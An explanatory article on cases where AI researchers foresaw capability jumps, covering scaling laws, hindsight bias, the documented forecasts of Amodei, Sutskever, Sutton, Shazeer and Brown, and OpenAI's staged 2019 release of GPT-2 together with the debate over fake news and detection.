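# Cases where researchers correctly anticipated a jump in AI capability before release

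## What counts as anticipating a capability jump

A capability jump is a large gain in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, beyond what most informed observers expected at the time. Several times since 2019, people who build these systems have predicted that a coming model or line of research would matter far more than their peers believed, and some were right. The best-known cases concern language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), especially OpenAI's GPT series. Judging such a case requires establishing what the person predicted, what information they had, and how much of the story was added after the outcome was known.

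### Training and measuring a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that during training, the network processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its mistakes. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count measures a model's size. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion.

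In the main stage of training, the network learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the algorithm compares those probabilities with what actually follows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is usually the average of the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right word. A model that typically gives the right word a chance of 1 in 100 has a loss of about 4.6, and one that gives it 1 in 10 has a loss of about 2.3.

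Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. For a leading model, the main training stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. As developers add compute, data and parameters together, loss falls so regularly that researchers can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law.

Users care about how well a model performs tasks rather than about its loss. Researchers compare models on tasks using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and call a model's scores on particular tasks its downstream performance. A model can do some tasks without further training. In few-shot learning, a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and the model continues the pattern for a fourth. Developers also refine models after the main stage of training, and since early 2025 a growing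 share of the gains has come from that refinement and from extra compute when the model is used.

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on what people expected. The research group Epoch AI instead compares gains with the past trend. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), its researchers fitted several candidate curves to past scores on four capability metrics and checked how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit. They found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics. But a gain that stays on trend can still surprise people who expected the trend to stop, as many did with scaling. Calling something a jump therefore requires evidence of what informed people believed beforehand, which is often thinner than the evidence about the model.

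### Four things a person may foresee

A forecaster may foresee a lower loss, a specific ability, a social or economic effect, or a date. Commentators often don't distinguish between these, so a forecaster who was right about one gets credit for all four.

The best-studied gap is the one between loss and ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Someone who had seen only the small models' results would have had no trend to extrapolate. The paper compares this to forecasting the weather. A single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal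 average, and a single task is a tiny part of everything that the loss averages over.

Part of this abruptness may come from the scoring. Suppose the answer to an arithmetic problem has three digits, all three must be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will score 0.8%. At 43% per digit it will score 8%, and at 93% it will score 80%. Steady gains in per-digit accuracy therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Changing the metric does not always smooth the curve, though, and researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

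*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments and an irregular one in another's. Lourie and colleagues limit the finding to current practice and allow that better methods may make scores more predictable.

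Later work supports this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the difficulty of predicting sudden abilities to smaller models all performing alike. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) identifies another source of noise. Refinement after the main training stage can bring out latent abilities, so models trained with similar compute end up performing very differently. Lower loss does go with better scores on average, so a loss forecast is a reason to expect gains somewhere, but it is a poor guide to which abilities will improve.

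Predicting an AI system's social effects goes a step beyond predicting its abilities. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists things one might want to predict about AI, including a new model's accuracy, the working hours a software firm will save, and how much a user will come to depend on a chatbot. The last two depend on what people do with the system, and even the people involved can misjudge such effects. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which software developers believed AI was making them faster, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks.

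Predicting when a jump will happen is separate from predicting which ability will improve and why, because a small error in the rate of progress becomes a large error in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software task that AI agents can complete with 80% success, starting from roughly half an hour. Going from half an hour to sixteen hours takes five doublings, or 35 months. If the true doubling time were four months, it would take 20 months, so a forecaster who was right about the ability and the reason could still miss the date by 15 months.

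### Four tests of a correct anticipation

A prediction counts as a correct anticipation of a capability jump to the extent that it passes four tests:

- The forecaster recorded it before the result existed.
- It could have failed, meaning that some realistic outcome would have shown it to be wrong.
- Informed peers did not already share it.
- It came true for roughly the reason that the forecaster gave.

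In a hypothetical example, a researcher named Mara emails her colleagues in March about a model that will start training in June with ten times the compute of its predecessor. She predicts that it will score at least 60% on a benchmark of legal questions where the predecessor scored 31%. Her reason is that smaller models lose track of long chains of conditions in a statute and larger ones do not. The median guess from eight colleagues is 38%. Training ends in September, and the model scores 64%.

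The email's date shows that Mara made her prediction before the release. The prediction was specific enough that a score of 45% would have refuted it, whereas almost any result would have fit a claim that the model would be "much better at law". Her colleagues' guesses show that she was not repeating common opinion. If their median had been 58%, her prediction would have been much less notable, though just as accurate.

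Her reason is harder to check. She was right about the mechanism if the gains fall mainly on questions with long chains of conditions. But if the benchmark's questions had leaked into the training text, she was right by accident. Such leaks, known as data contamination, are a real possibility, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that most developers do not currently track or disclose them. In either case, Mara predicted only what the model would be able to do, not whether law firms would find a use for it.

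### Foresight and early knowledge

If Mara had instead sent the same email in October, after the tests but before the public release, she would have been reporting a private measurement rather than making a forecast. This is true even though outsiders would have been just as surprised when the model appeared.

Much of what looks like foresight in AI comes from people who have already seen the results, because companies train and test models well before anyone outside sees them. In July 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. An employee who knew that result and told friends that AI was about to get much better at mathematics would have been right, and worth listening to. But the warning would have shown that the employee had inside information and was willing to share it, and would have been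 little evidence of their judgement. Outsiders would struggle to tell inside information from foresight because, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, they know especially little about the systems that companies use only internally.

The boundary is sometimes unclear. A developer who has trained ten small models and extrapolates to a large one has private data but is still making a forecast, because the large model could perform worse than predicted. A finished model can also surprise its makers. Ganguli and colleagues observe that people can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. They cite a video game that used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play, which players found they could get to discuss any topic with the right inputs. A developer with a trained model can therefore still show foresight about its uses,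 its effects on society or the model after it. Judging any warning made before a release requires knowing what the speaker had already measured and which part of the claim went beyond that.

### Hindsight bias and the memory of successes

Many accounts of who anticipated a capability jump were written after it happened, when hindsight bias can affect them. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines this as the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to predict than it was. The paper distinguishes three levels: misremembering an earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), seeing the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen"), and overrating one's own ability to predict it ("I knew it would happen"). It is healthy to apply what we learn from events to present and future decisions, but a mistake to project that knowledge back onto the past.

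The main problem with recollections is misremembering, which psychologists have measured directly. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students in Israel to put probabilities on possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. After the visits, without having warned them, the researchers asked the same students to recall their figures or, if they couldn't, to reconstruct them. About three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. On the line the researchers fitted to the typical answers, an original estimate of 10% corresponded to a remembered estimate of about 58%.

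Later studies support the memory effect better than some related effects. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, covers a related 1975 experiment in which people who knew an outcome tried to judge it as if they did not. It lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the reverse of the usual claim, yet their recall of their own expectations still shifted toward what had happened. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, about 400 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that remembered forecasts lean toward the outcome,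 but not that everyone finds the past obvious.

Capability jumps are likely to produce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias once people find a coherent explanation, and an increase in model size readily provides one. New information also strengthens memories that fit it, but not those that don't. A researcher who had both hopes and doubts about scaling in 2018 may sincerely remember only the hopes.

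Selection among people and statements adds to this, even when people remember accurately. Interviewers seek out people whose bets succeeded. If someone makes twenty bold predictions, readers will quote the one that came true. With enough predictions in circulation, a few will come true by luck, so a record of successes means little unless it also includes the failures.

### Ranking the kinds of evidence

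Evidence about past anticipations comes in five main kinds, listed here from the most to the least resistant to these distortions.

| Kind of evidence | Protection against hindsight bias | Protection against selective memory |
|---|---|---|
| Scored contests | Strong: organisers hold every forecast from before the result | Strong: misses stay in the score, next to other people's forecasts |
| Registered numerical predictions | Strong: the number and the date are fixed | Partial: the forecaster may publish only the successes |
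| Dated documents | Fair: the words are fixed, but readers can stretch vague ones to fit | Weak: admirers dig out the hits and leave the misses in the archive |
| Money | Mixed: the sum and date are fixed, but investors often explain their reasons later | Partial: losses leave accounts behind, though they attract fewer profiles |
| Recollections | Weak: memory shifts toward the outcome | Weak: people who were wrong have less reason to reminisce |

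How to rank documents and investments as evidence of anticipation is debatable. An investment costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But people invest for many reasons, including fear of missing out, and a payment alone isn't evidence of which ability the investor expected. A dated memo that explains an investment is stronger evidence than an essay or a payment alone.

Resistance to hindsight is only one measure of good evidence. A forecasting contest covers only the questions its organisers asked, which may not include the ability that turned out to matter. A recollection may be the only record of a conversation in which someone predicted the jump. Even a reliable date on a document does not establish whether its author had already tested the model.

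## What individual researchers said beforehand

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's GPT-3 project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, has given the best-known account of a researcher expecting scale to work. Most of it comes from interviews he gave in 2023 or later, after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had proved him right. The forecasts of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who also appears in Amodei's account, are better documented, and several of them failed.

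### Amodei's path from speech to language

Amodei came to AI from biology. In November 2014 he joined a laboratory at the Chinese search company Baidu. The company had given the researcher Andrew Ng a budget of $100 million, according to Big Technology (2025). Amodei's task was to help build the best possible speech recognition system, and he had plenty of data and chips. He described the work to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*.

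Amodei was new to the field, so he tried the simplest experiments he could think of. The speech system used a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step. He added layers, trained it for longer, and gave it new data so that it saw each example fewer times. Its performance followed very consistent patterns. He calls this "beginner's luck", because a young academic who needed a clever new idea would have had little reason to run such simple tests. At first he assumed these patterns held only for speech.

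Some evidence from the time supports this part of the account. *Deep Speech 2*, the Baidu team's December 2015 paper, reported that errors fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data. Greg Diamos, a colleague, told Big Technology that the link between scale and performance was the most significant discovery he had ever seen, though he too was speaking a decade later. In 2017, other Baidu researchers published measurements of similar trends in several fields. Amodei very probably saw the trend he describes, but a paper on speech can't confirm what he expected of AI in general.

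A belief in scale was not unusual in that laboratory. Ng has said that his Stanford group made a chart around 2010 showing that larger models of several kinds performed better. He said the chart persuaded him to make scaling the first goal of Google Brain, the research team he started. Amodei recalls not knowing that other researchers thought differently, which may be partly because he worked for Ng.

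Shortly before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Amodei met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that a network will improve on any subject if it has good data, enough room and no numerical obstacles. Over the next two years he saw the same pattern in OpenAI's work on robotics and on Dota, a competitive video game. Many researchers considered robotics a counterexample, but Amodei thought it was only short of data, and that robots improved as usual with the data available.

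GPT-1, which Alec Radford built at OpenAI, convinced Amodei. He had already reasoned that predicting text well requires a lot of other knowledge. A model needs arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals", and it needs to track what each character believes to continue a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room. GPT-1 supported this idea because, after learning to predict text, it needed only a little further training to do other language tasks.

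Amodei told Patel in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that in 2019 he had given scaling about a 50% chance, which he considered much higher than anyone else's estimate. Hindsight bias tends to inflate remembered probabilities, so his real figure may have been lower. A 50% forecast is also hard to refute, because it scores the same whether or not the event happens. The forecast would be notable for how far it differed from his peers' estimates, but the evidence for that difference is mainly his own account. He told Fortune (2023) that his group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most colleagues that extra compute would keep improving the models, almost without end.

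Those colleagues may remember it differently. According to To Vima, Amodei's group left OpenAI in late 2020 partly over power and credit, so the people who can say who believed in scaling first also have a stake in the answer. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of its compute to build GPT-3, which suggests that by then its leaders shared much of his belief in scaling.

### The "Big Blob of Compute" memo

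Amodei says that he set out his view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It covered AI in general, including robots and game-playing systems. Its claim, as he summarised it to Patel in 2026, was that clever new methods matter little and that only a few things matter much. He thinks that he listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
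4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, meaning a goal that training can pursue with ever more compute, such as predicting text or earning a reward
6. normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
7. conditioning, a related way of keeping training numerically stable

The sixth and seventh belong together in his account, and he was vague about where one ended and the other began.

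The hypothesis would have been wrong if the large gains since 2017 had come from a string of new methods, with size making little difference. It may not have been entirely right, however. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that older network designs would probably have improved at a different rate because, unlike the Transformer, they cannot look far back in a text. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in June 2017, and nearly all current language models use it. It was a clever new method, and the hypothesis does not include network design among its seven factors.

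The date of the memo is also uncertain. Amodei places it in 2017 but says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have the year wrong, or he may mean that he had seen early versions inside the company, since he also describes Radford as working on GPT-1 in 2017. The order matters because GPT-1 is the result that convinced him. If he wrote the memo after GPT-1, he was extending a language result he already knew rather than forecasting from speech, games and robots. Either way, he wrote it before GPT-2 and GPT-3.

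The public knows the memo mainly through its author's later descriptions. The phrase was in use by 2023, when Patel asked him about "big blobs of compute", but the list above comes from an interview three years later. The fifth item most needs checking. Developers now train models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train them to earn rewards on tasks such as mathematics. If the original memo named both objectives as things that would scale, it showed impressive foresight. But this is also the item its author could most easily have made more specific in hindsight without meaning to.

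### Sutskever's posts and emails

Sutskever published some of his early views, so they are easier to check. In January 2015, while working at Google, he wrote in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* that a large, deep network with enough labelled examples would probably solve a hard problem. The piece was a guest post on another researcher's blog. Its text is dated 8 January, and ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015) quoted it a week later.

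One of Sutskever's main arguments starts from how slowly neurons fire. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire only about ten times in the tenth of a second a person needs to recognise a face. A ten-layer network also works in ten successive steps. If ten steps are enough for the brain, a large ten-layer network should be able to do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second, provided training finds the right connections. Sutskever admitted that this was a plausible hypothesis rather than a scientific fact, since real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones. He also admitted that nobody could tell in advance whether a network would solve a particular problem.

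Sutskever made a similar case on a podcast in 2015. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes him as saying that a large dataset and a simple algorithm produce good results, and that this is an empirical fact that no theorem proves. The writer was "taken aback" by how right Sutskever had been. The quote is genuine, but it resurfaced ten years later because it had proved correct.

These statements are weaker as predictions of GPT-3 than they look. Sutskever did not think he was saying anything controversial when he told David Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that "everybody knows" one needs a lot of data and a big network. He was also talking about supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for every example. GPT models learn mostly from unlabelled text, an approach then usually called unsupervised learning. Sutskever described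 unsupervised learning as "completely mysterious" in January 2015, and in August he said that it had not yet made a profound difference to any important application. He did expect an explosion of new uses once researchers understood it, but he did not suggest in either piece that a large network could make those uses possible just by predicting text.

Sutskever's emails to Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, contain firmer forecasts. OpenAI (2024) published them in December 2024 during Musk's lawsuit against the company. In February 2016, about two months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote that the field lacked key ideas, and that big clusters of machines were well worth having but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he was attributing 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. The reason he gave was that engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds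 of chips in a single experiment, making it 100 times larger than one machine could manage in a similar time. His faith in large experiments therefore seems to have grown as the equipment improved.

The emails of June and July 2017 also put dates on their forecasts:

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program solves one-on-one Dota | July 2017 | About a month late: it beat the best players on 11 August |
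| A defence completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) | End of August 2017 | Missed |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | December 2017 | Missed: OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in October 2019 |
| Robotics is completely solved | July 2020 | Missed |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed |
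| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed |
| Convincing chatbots exist, but none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |

Several of the predictions that missed their dates were still right about the direction, as AI systems have since done well in mathematics and programming contests. Sutskever's reasons were less accurate. In June he called self-play a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In self-play, AI agents improve by competing with one another. In July he expected researchers to find the right algorithm in competitive simulations. The next jumps came instead from training models on human writing, an approach he barely discussed.

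The emails are useful because they include both correct and incorrect predictions, though OpenAI chose which ones to release and some passages are blacked out. They also make Amodei's memory of the "just want to learn" remark more believable, since Sutskever was saying similar things in public in 2015. His confidence later became a slogan, as in the title of *Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), which used slides credited to Sutskever for a University of Toronto course. One slide still lists why deep networks work on unseen examples as partly an open question.

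### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson" on his website in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where search or learning on a larger scale had overtaken attempts to program in what experts know. Some informed peers disagreed, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who replied within days that people were still supplying much of the ingenuity, for instance in designing the networks.

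Amodei told Patel that the hypothesis in Sutton's essay is "basically the same" as that of his memo. But Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who had interviewed him, paraphrased his objection as being that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus custom-built exercises, to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Sutton may be wrong about that, but he can hold to the essay's argument and still doubt language models, so the argument was not a prediction of GPT-3. It also named no model, ability or date. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the more specific case for language models in 2020, after GPT-3 had appeared.

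### Shazeer's memo and Google's decision

Noam Shazeer, a long-serving Google engineer, had in the words of the Dwarkesh Podcast "invented or co-invented" the main techniques behind modern language models, including the Transformer. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called Meena, which Google described in a paper in January 2020. Around that time Shazeer wrote an internal memo titled "Meena Eats the World". According to later press reports, which relied on people who knew the document, he predicted that the chatbot could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars.

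Shazeer had already seen what Meena could do, so his forecast was only about what would follow. He correctly predicted that large numbers of people would talk to language models, as they have since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. His larger claims have not come true so far, since Google's search engine is still there and no chatbot has earned trillions. Without the text, we can't tell whether he gave a date or attached conditions.

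Google did not release Meena to the public. Shazeer criticised Google when he left in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company, as Fast Company reports. Google later brought him back at a reported cost of $2.7 billion (The Information, *Google’s $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company’s Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts*).

Shazeer foresaw the importance of chatbots while he was at Google, but the company, which was cautious about releasing them, should not be credited with his foresight. An organisation acts on a forecast only if someone with authority believes it and thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Google had a reputation and a very profitable search business to protect, and early chatbots often produced false or offensive text. Its managers could have accepted everything Shazeer said about the technology and still held Meena back. They might also have seen other confident memos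 about products that failed. Anyone outside Google who judged the state of chatbots in 2021 by what the company had released would have underestimated it.

### Brown's forecast about longer thinking

Before joining OpenAI in July 2023, Noam Brown had built poker programs that beat top professionals, partly by computing for a while before each decision. When he joined, he announced publicly that he would look for a general version of this method. He pointed to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, where he estimated that computing before each move was worth as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training. If he succeeded, he wrote, there might one day be language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4, though their answers could also be 1,000 times slower and more expensive.

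In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Scores rose as the model spent longer reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1's successor, o3, it reported that a further tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning still brought clear gains.

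Brown's posts came three months before the internal breakthrough, which TubeGraph, a site that summarises video interviews, dates to about October 2023, so he was not passing on that result. In the breakthrough, researchers let a model think for longer, and it began to try different strategies, break problems into parts and correct its own mistakes.

On the other tests the result is mixed. Brown's forecast was conditional, and he gave no measure for "1,000 times better," so it would have been hard to prove wrong. The general idea was also familiar, since researchers had shown by 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Brown's distinctive claim was that the gains from thinking would be enormous, as they had been in games, and he was largely right. The method was different, though. Poker and Go programs search through possible moves, whereas o1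 learned through reinforcement learning to reason in text. The games had also not revealed that the approach needs a strong underlying model. According to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, longer thinking helps only once the model is at about the level of GPT-4.

TubeGraph reports that Brown gives OpenAI much of the credit for o1 because the company was willing to invest heavily in a risky direction that could disrupt how it built models.

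### How far these statements can be trusted

The record is uneven, and some of the boldest claims have the weakest documents behind them.

| Statement | Written | Became public | Text from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's guest post | January 2015 | January 2015 | Available |
| Sutskever's emails to Musk | February 2016 to July 2017 | December 2024 | Available, partly blacked out |
| Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" memo | 2017 or 2018 | Through interviews, by 2023 | Known mainly from his descriptions |
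| Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" | March 2019 | March 2019 | Available |
| Shazeer's Meena memo | About 2020 | Through later press reports | Known from people who had read it |
| Brown's posts | July 2023 | July 2023 | Available |

The available texts show that a few researchers expected a great deal from scale before the models that made it famous. They also give the researchers' reasons, which a bare probability would not. But none of these statements includes a number that can be checked against the performance of GPT-2, GPT-3 or o1, and the only series of dated forecasts, Sutskever's, was mostly wrong.

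The documents are also not enough to establish that these people were better forecasters than their colleagues, because nobody kept a comparable record of confident memos about ideas that failed. In 2017 that record would have included part of OpenAI's programme. In the same email in which he stressed big experiments, Sutskever also promised quick success with robot hands, and he was most enthusiastic about self-play, which he called "magical".

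## The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model, out of concern that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. AI researchers usually publish the models they write about, and many thought the warning absurd. OpenAI's expectations are easier to check than those in most memos and emails, because the company put them in dated public posts and updated them three times in nine months. One of the people responsible later scored their accuracy.

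### How OpenAI reached its decision

The most detailed account is *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis. Shevlane interviewed AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, including several OpenAI employees, who appear under pseudonyms. They were speaking from memory, but ChatGPT did not yet exist, so they had less reason to improve the story in hindsight than people interviewed after 2022.

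OpenAI was already considering secrecy in 2018, when it had little to keep secret. That year some of its staff co-wrote a report on the malicious use of AI, in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. Soon afterwards the company adopted a charter, in which it said it expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making that argument in public.

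OpenAI developed GPT-2 later that year. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron recalled that staff tried out the model throughout its development and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". He was unsure what to think, as were most people he asked. Some told him not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018. The worry grew as training continued and the model's writing improved. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues and told them how many attempts each had taken, so that nobody would mistake a lucky result for a typical one.

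Fear of misuse was part of the motive, but Cameron and a colleague both said that the decision was also partly symbolic. They expected AI to advance quickly and thought researchers would need years to get used to withholding dangerous work. They thought it was better to start with a model that posed a modest danger, even if people laughed, than to wait until the danger was serious.

On 29 January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post that finally prompted OpenAI to go public. The post described Transformer-XL, a related network design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that other groups would soon release similar models without warning the public about them, and that OpenAI should speak first. OpenAI announced GPT-2 sixteen days after Google's post.

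### What OpenAI had measured and what it predicted

OpenAI had already finished GPT-2 when it announced the model, so much of the announcement reported results rather than predictions. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) stated that GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor and more than ten times the training data. Given the opening of a text, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable, but it also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

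The predictions concerned what people would do with such a model, how soon others would build one, and what larger models would achieve. In the post, OpenAI said fairly directly that it expected performance on tasks such as translation and question answering to keep rising with more compute and data. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, recalled five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that staff looked at GPT-2 and saw all its possible successors, because they had already begun their research on scaling laws. He wrote this after those successors had appeared, but the February post supports his account.

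OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. It first reported the parameter counts of the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | People could use such models for writing assistants and better chatbots, but also for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. Some researchers could reproduce the full model, but withholding it would limit how many did so at first. |
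| May | 355 million | This version carries a substantially lower risk of misuse than the full model, and many others could already build something similar. |
| 20 August | 774 million | The full model will probably follow in a few months. The problems of large models will grow over time. |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Detection will become harder as models grow, and misuse will become likelier as their text becomes more reliable and coherent. |

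OpenAI did not have this schedule in February, when it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release" for its plan to watch what people did with each version before releasing a larger one.

### The findings of August 2019

By August OpenAI could check some of its claims. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had asked people whether news articles were credible. OpenAI reported with its third release that, in one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles the readers saw, which helped the model. The November edition of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) put the figure for the two largest versions at about 75%. For that figure, the researchers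 had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts.

Kreps and McCain then replaced the human selector with a simple automatic filter, which is closer to how a large spam operation would work. Average credibility out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full one.

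Detection programs reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, in percent, but OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need 99.9% or more. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts written by people, so people will have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, they would have written fewer than one in ten.

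OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-sized version.

### The critics' case

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many specialists thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could therefore only be withholding it to attract attention. Jeremy Howard had helped to develop the methods behind such models, and he agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of something the same team had published months earlier. But every layperson he had talked to was amazed by it, and he thought the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that it can be done at all.

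The critics were right that the method was mainstream, but they drew the wrong conclusion. When a familiar method keeps improving as models get larger, the lack of a new idea is a reason to expect more progress, because anyone with enough chips can build a larger one.

They also thought the measured gain was small. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had improved the record on WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, by 0.8. GPT-2 had lowered the record perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, from 18.3 to 17.5. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words. The gain on WikiText-103 was one of the smaller ones. GPT-2 lowered the record from 39 to 18 on WikiText-2, and from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, without training on material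 specific to these tests. On summarisation and translation it was still far behind specialised systems. None of these benchmarks measured whether a page of text would fool a reader.

The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to settle. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they wait to publish. Matt Gardner, a researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news. OpenAI replied that it was unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous and was more concerned about text generators in general. Its February post described the decision as an experiment that might be wrong, though it also invited readers to apply for jobs. OpenAI stood to gain from attention,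 and Microsoft invested in it that July, but the warning could still have been sincere.

Other critics accepted the danger but thought that OpenAI was hindering the defence by withholding the model. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news. Grover could recognise its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. Vanya Cohen, who helped to replicate GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that if a text generator is also the best detector of its own output, withholding it leaves defenders worse off. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), added that fakes lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with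 Photoshop. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

OpenAI's own work on detection weakened the argument from Grover. OpenAI adapted RoBERTa, which has a different design and is not built to write text, into a detector that recognised the full GPT-2's output about 95% of the time. RoBERTa did better than versions of GPT-2 of the same size. Training such a detector requires samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published a large collection from all four versions in May.

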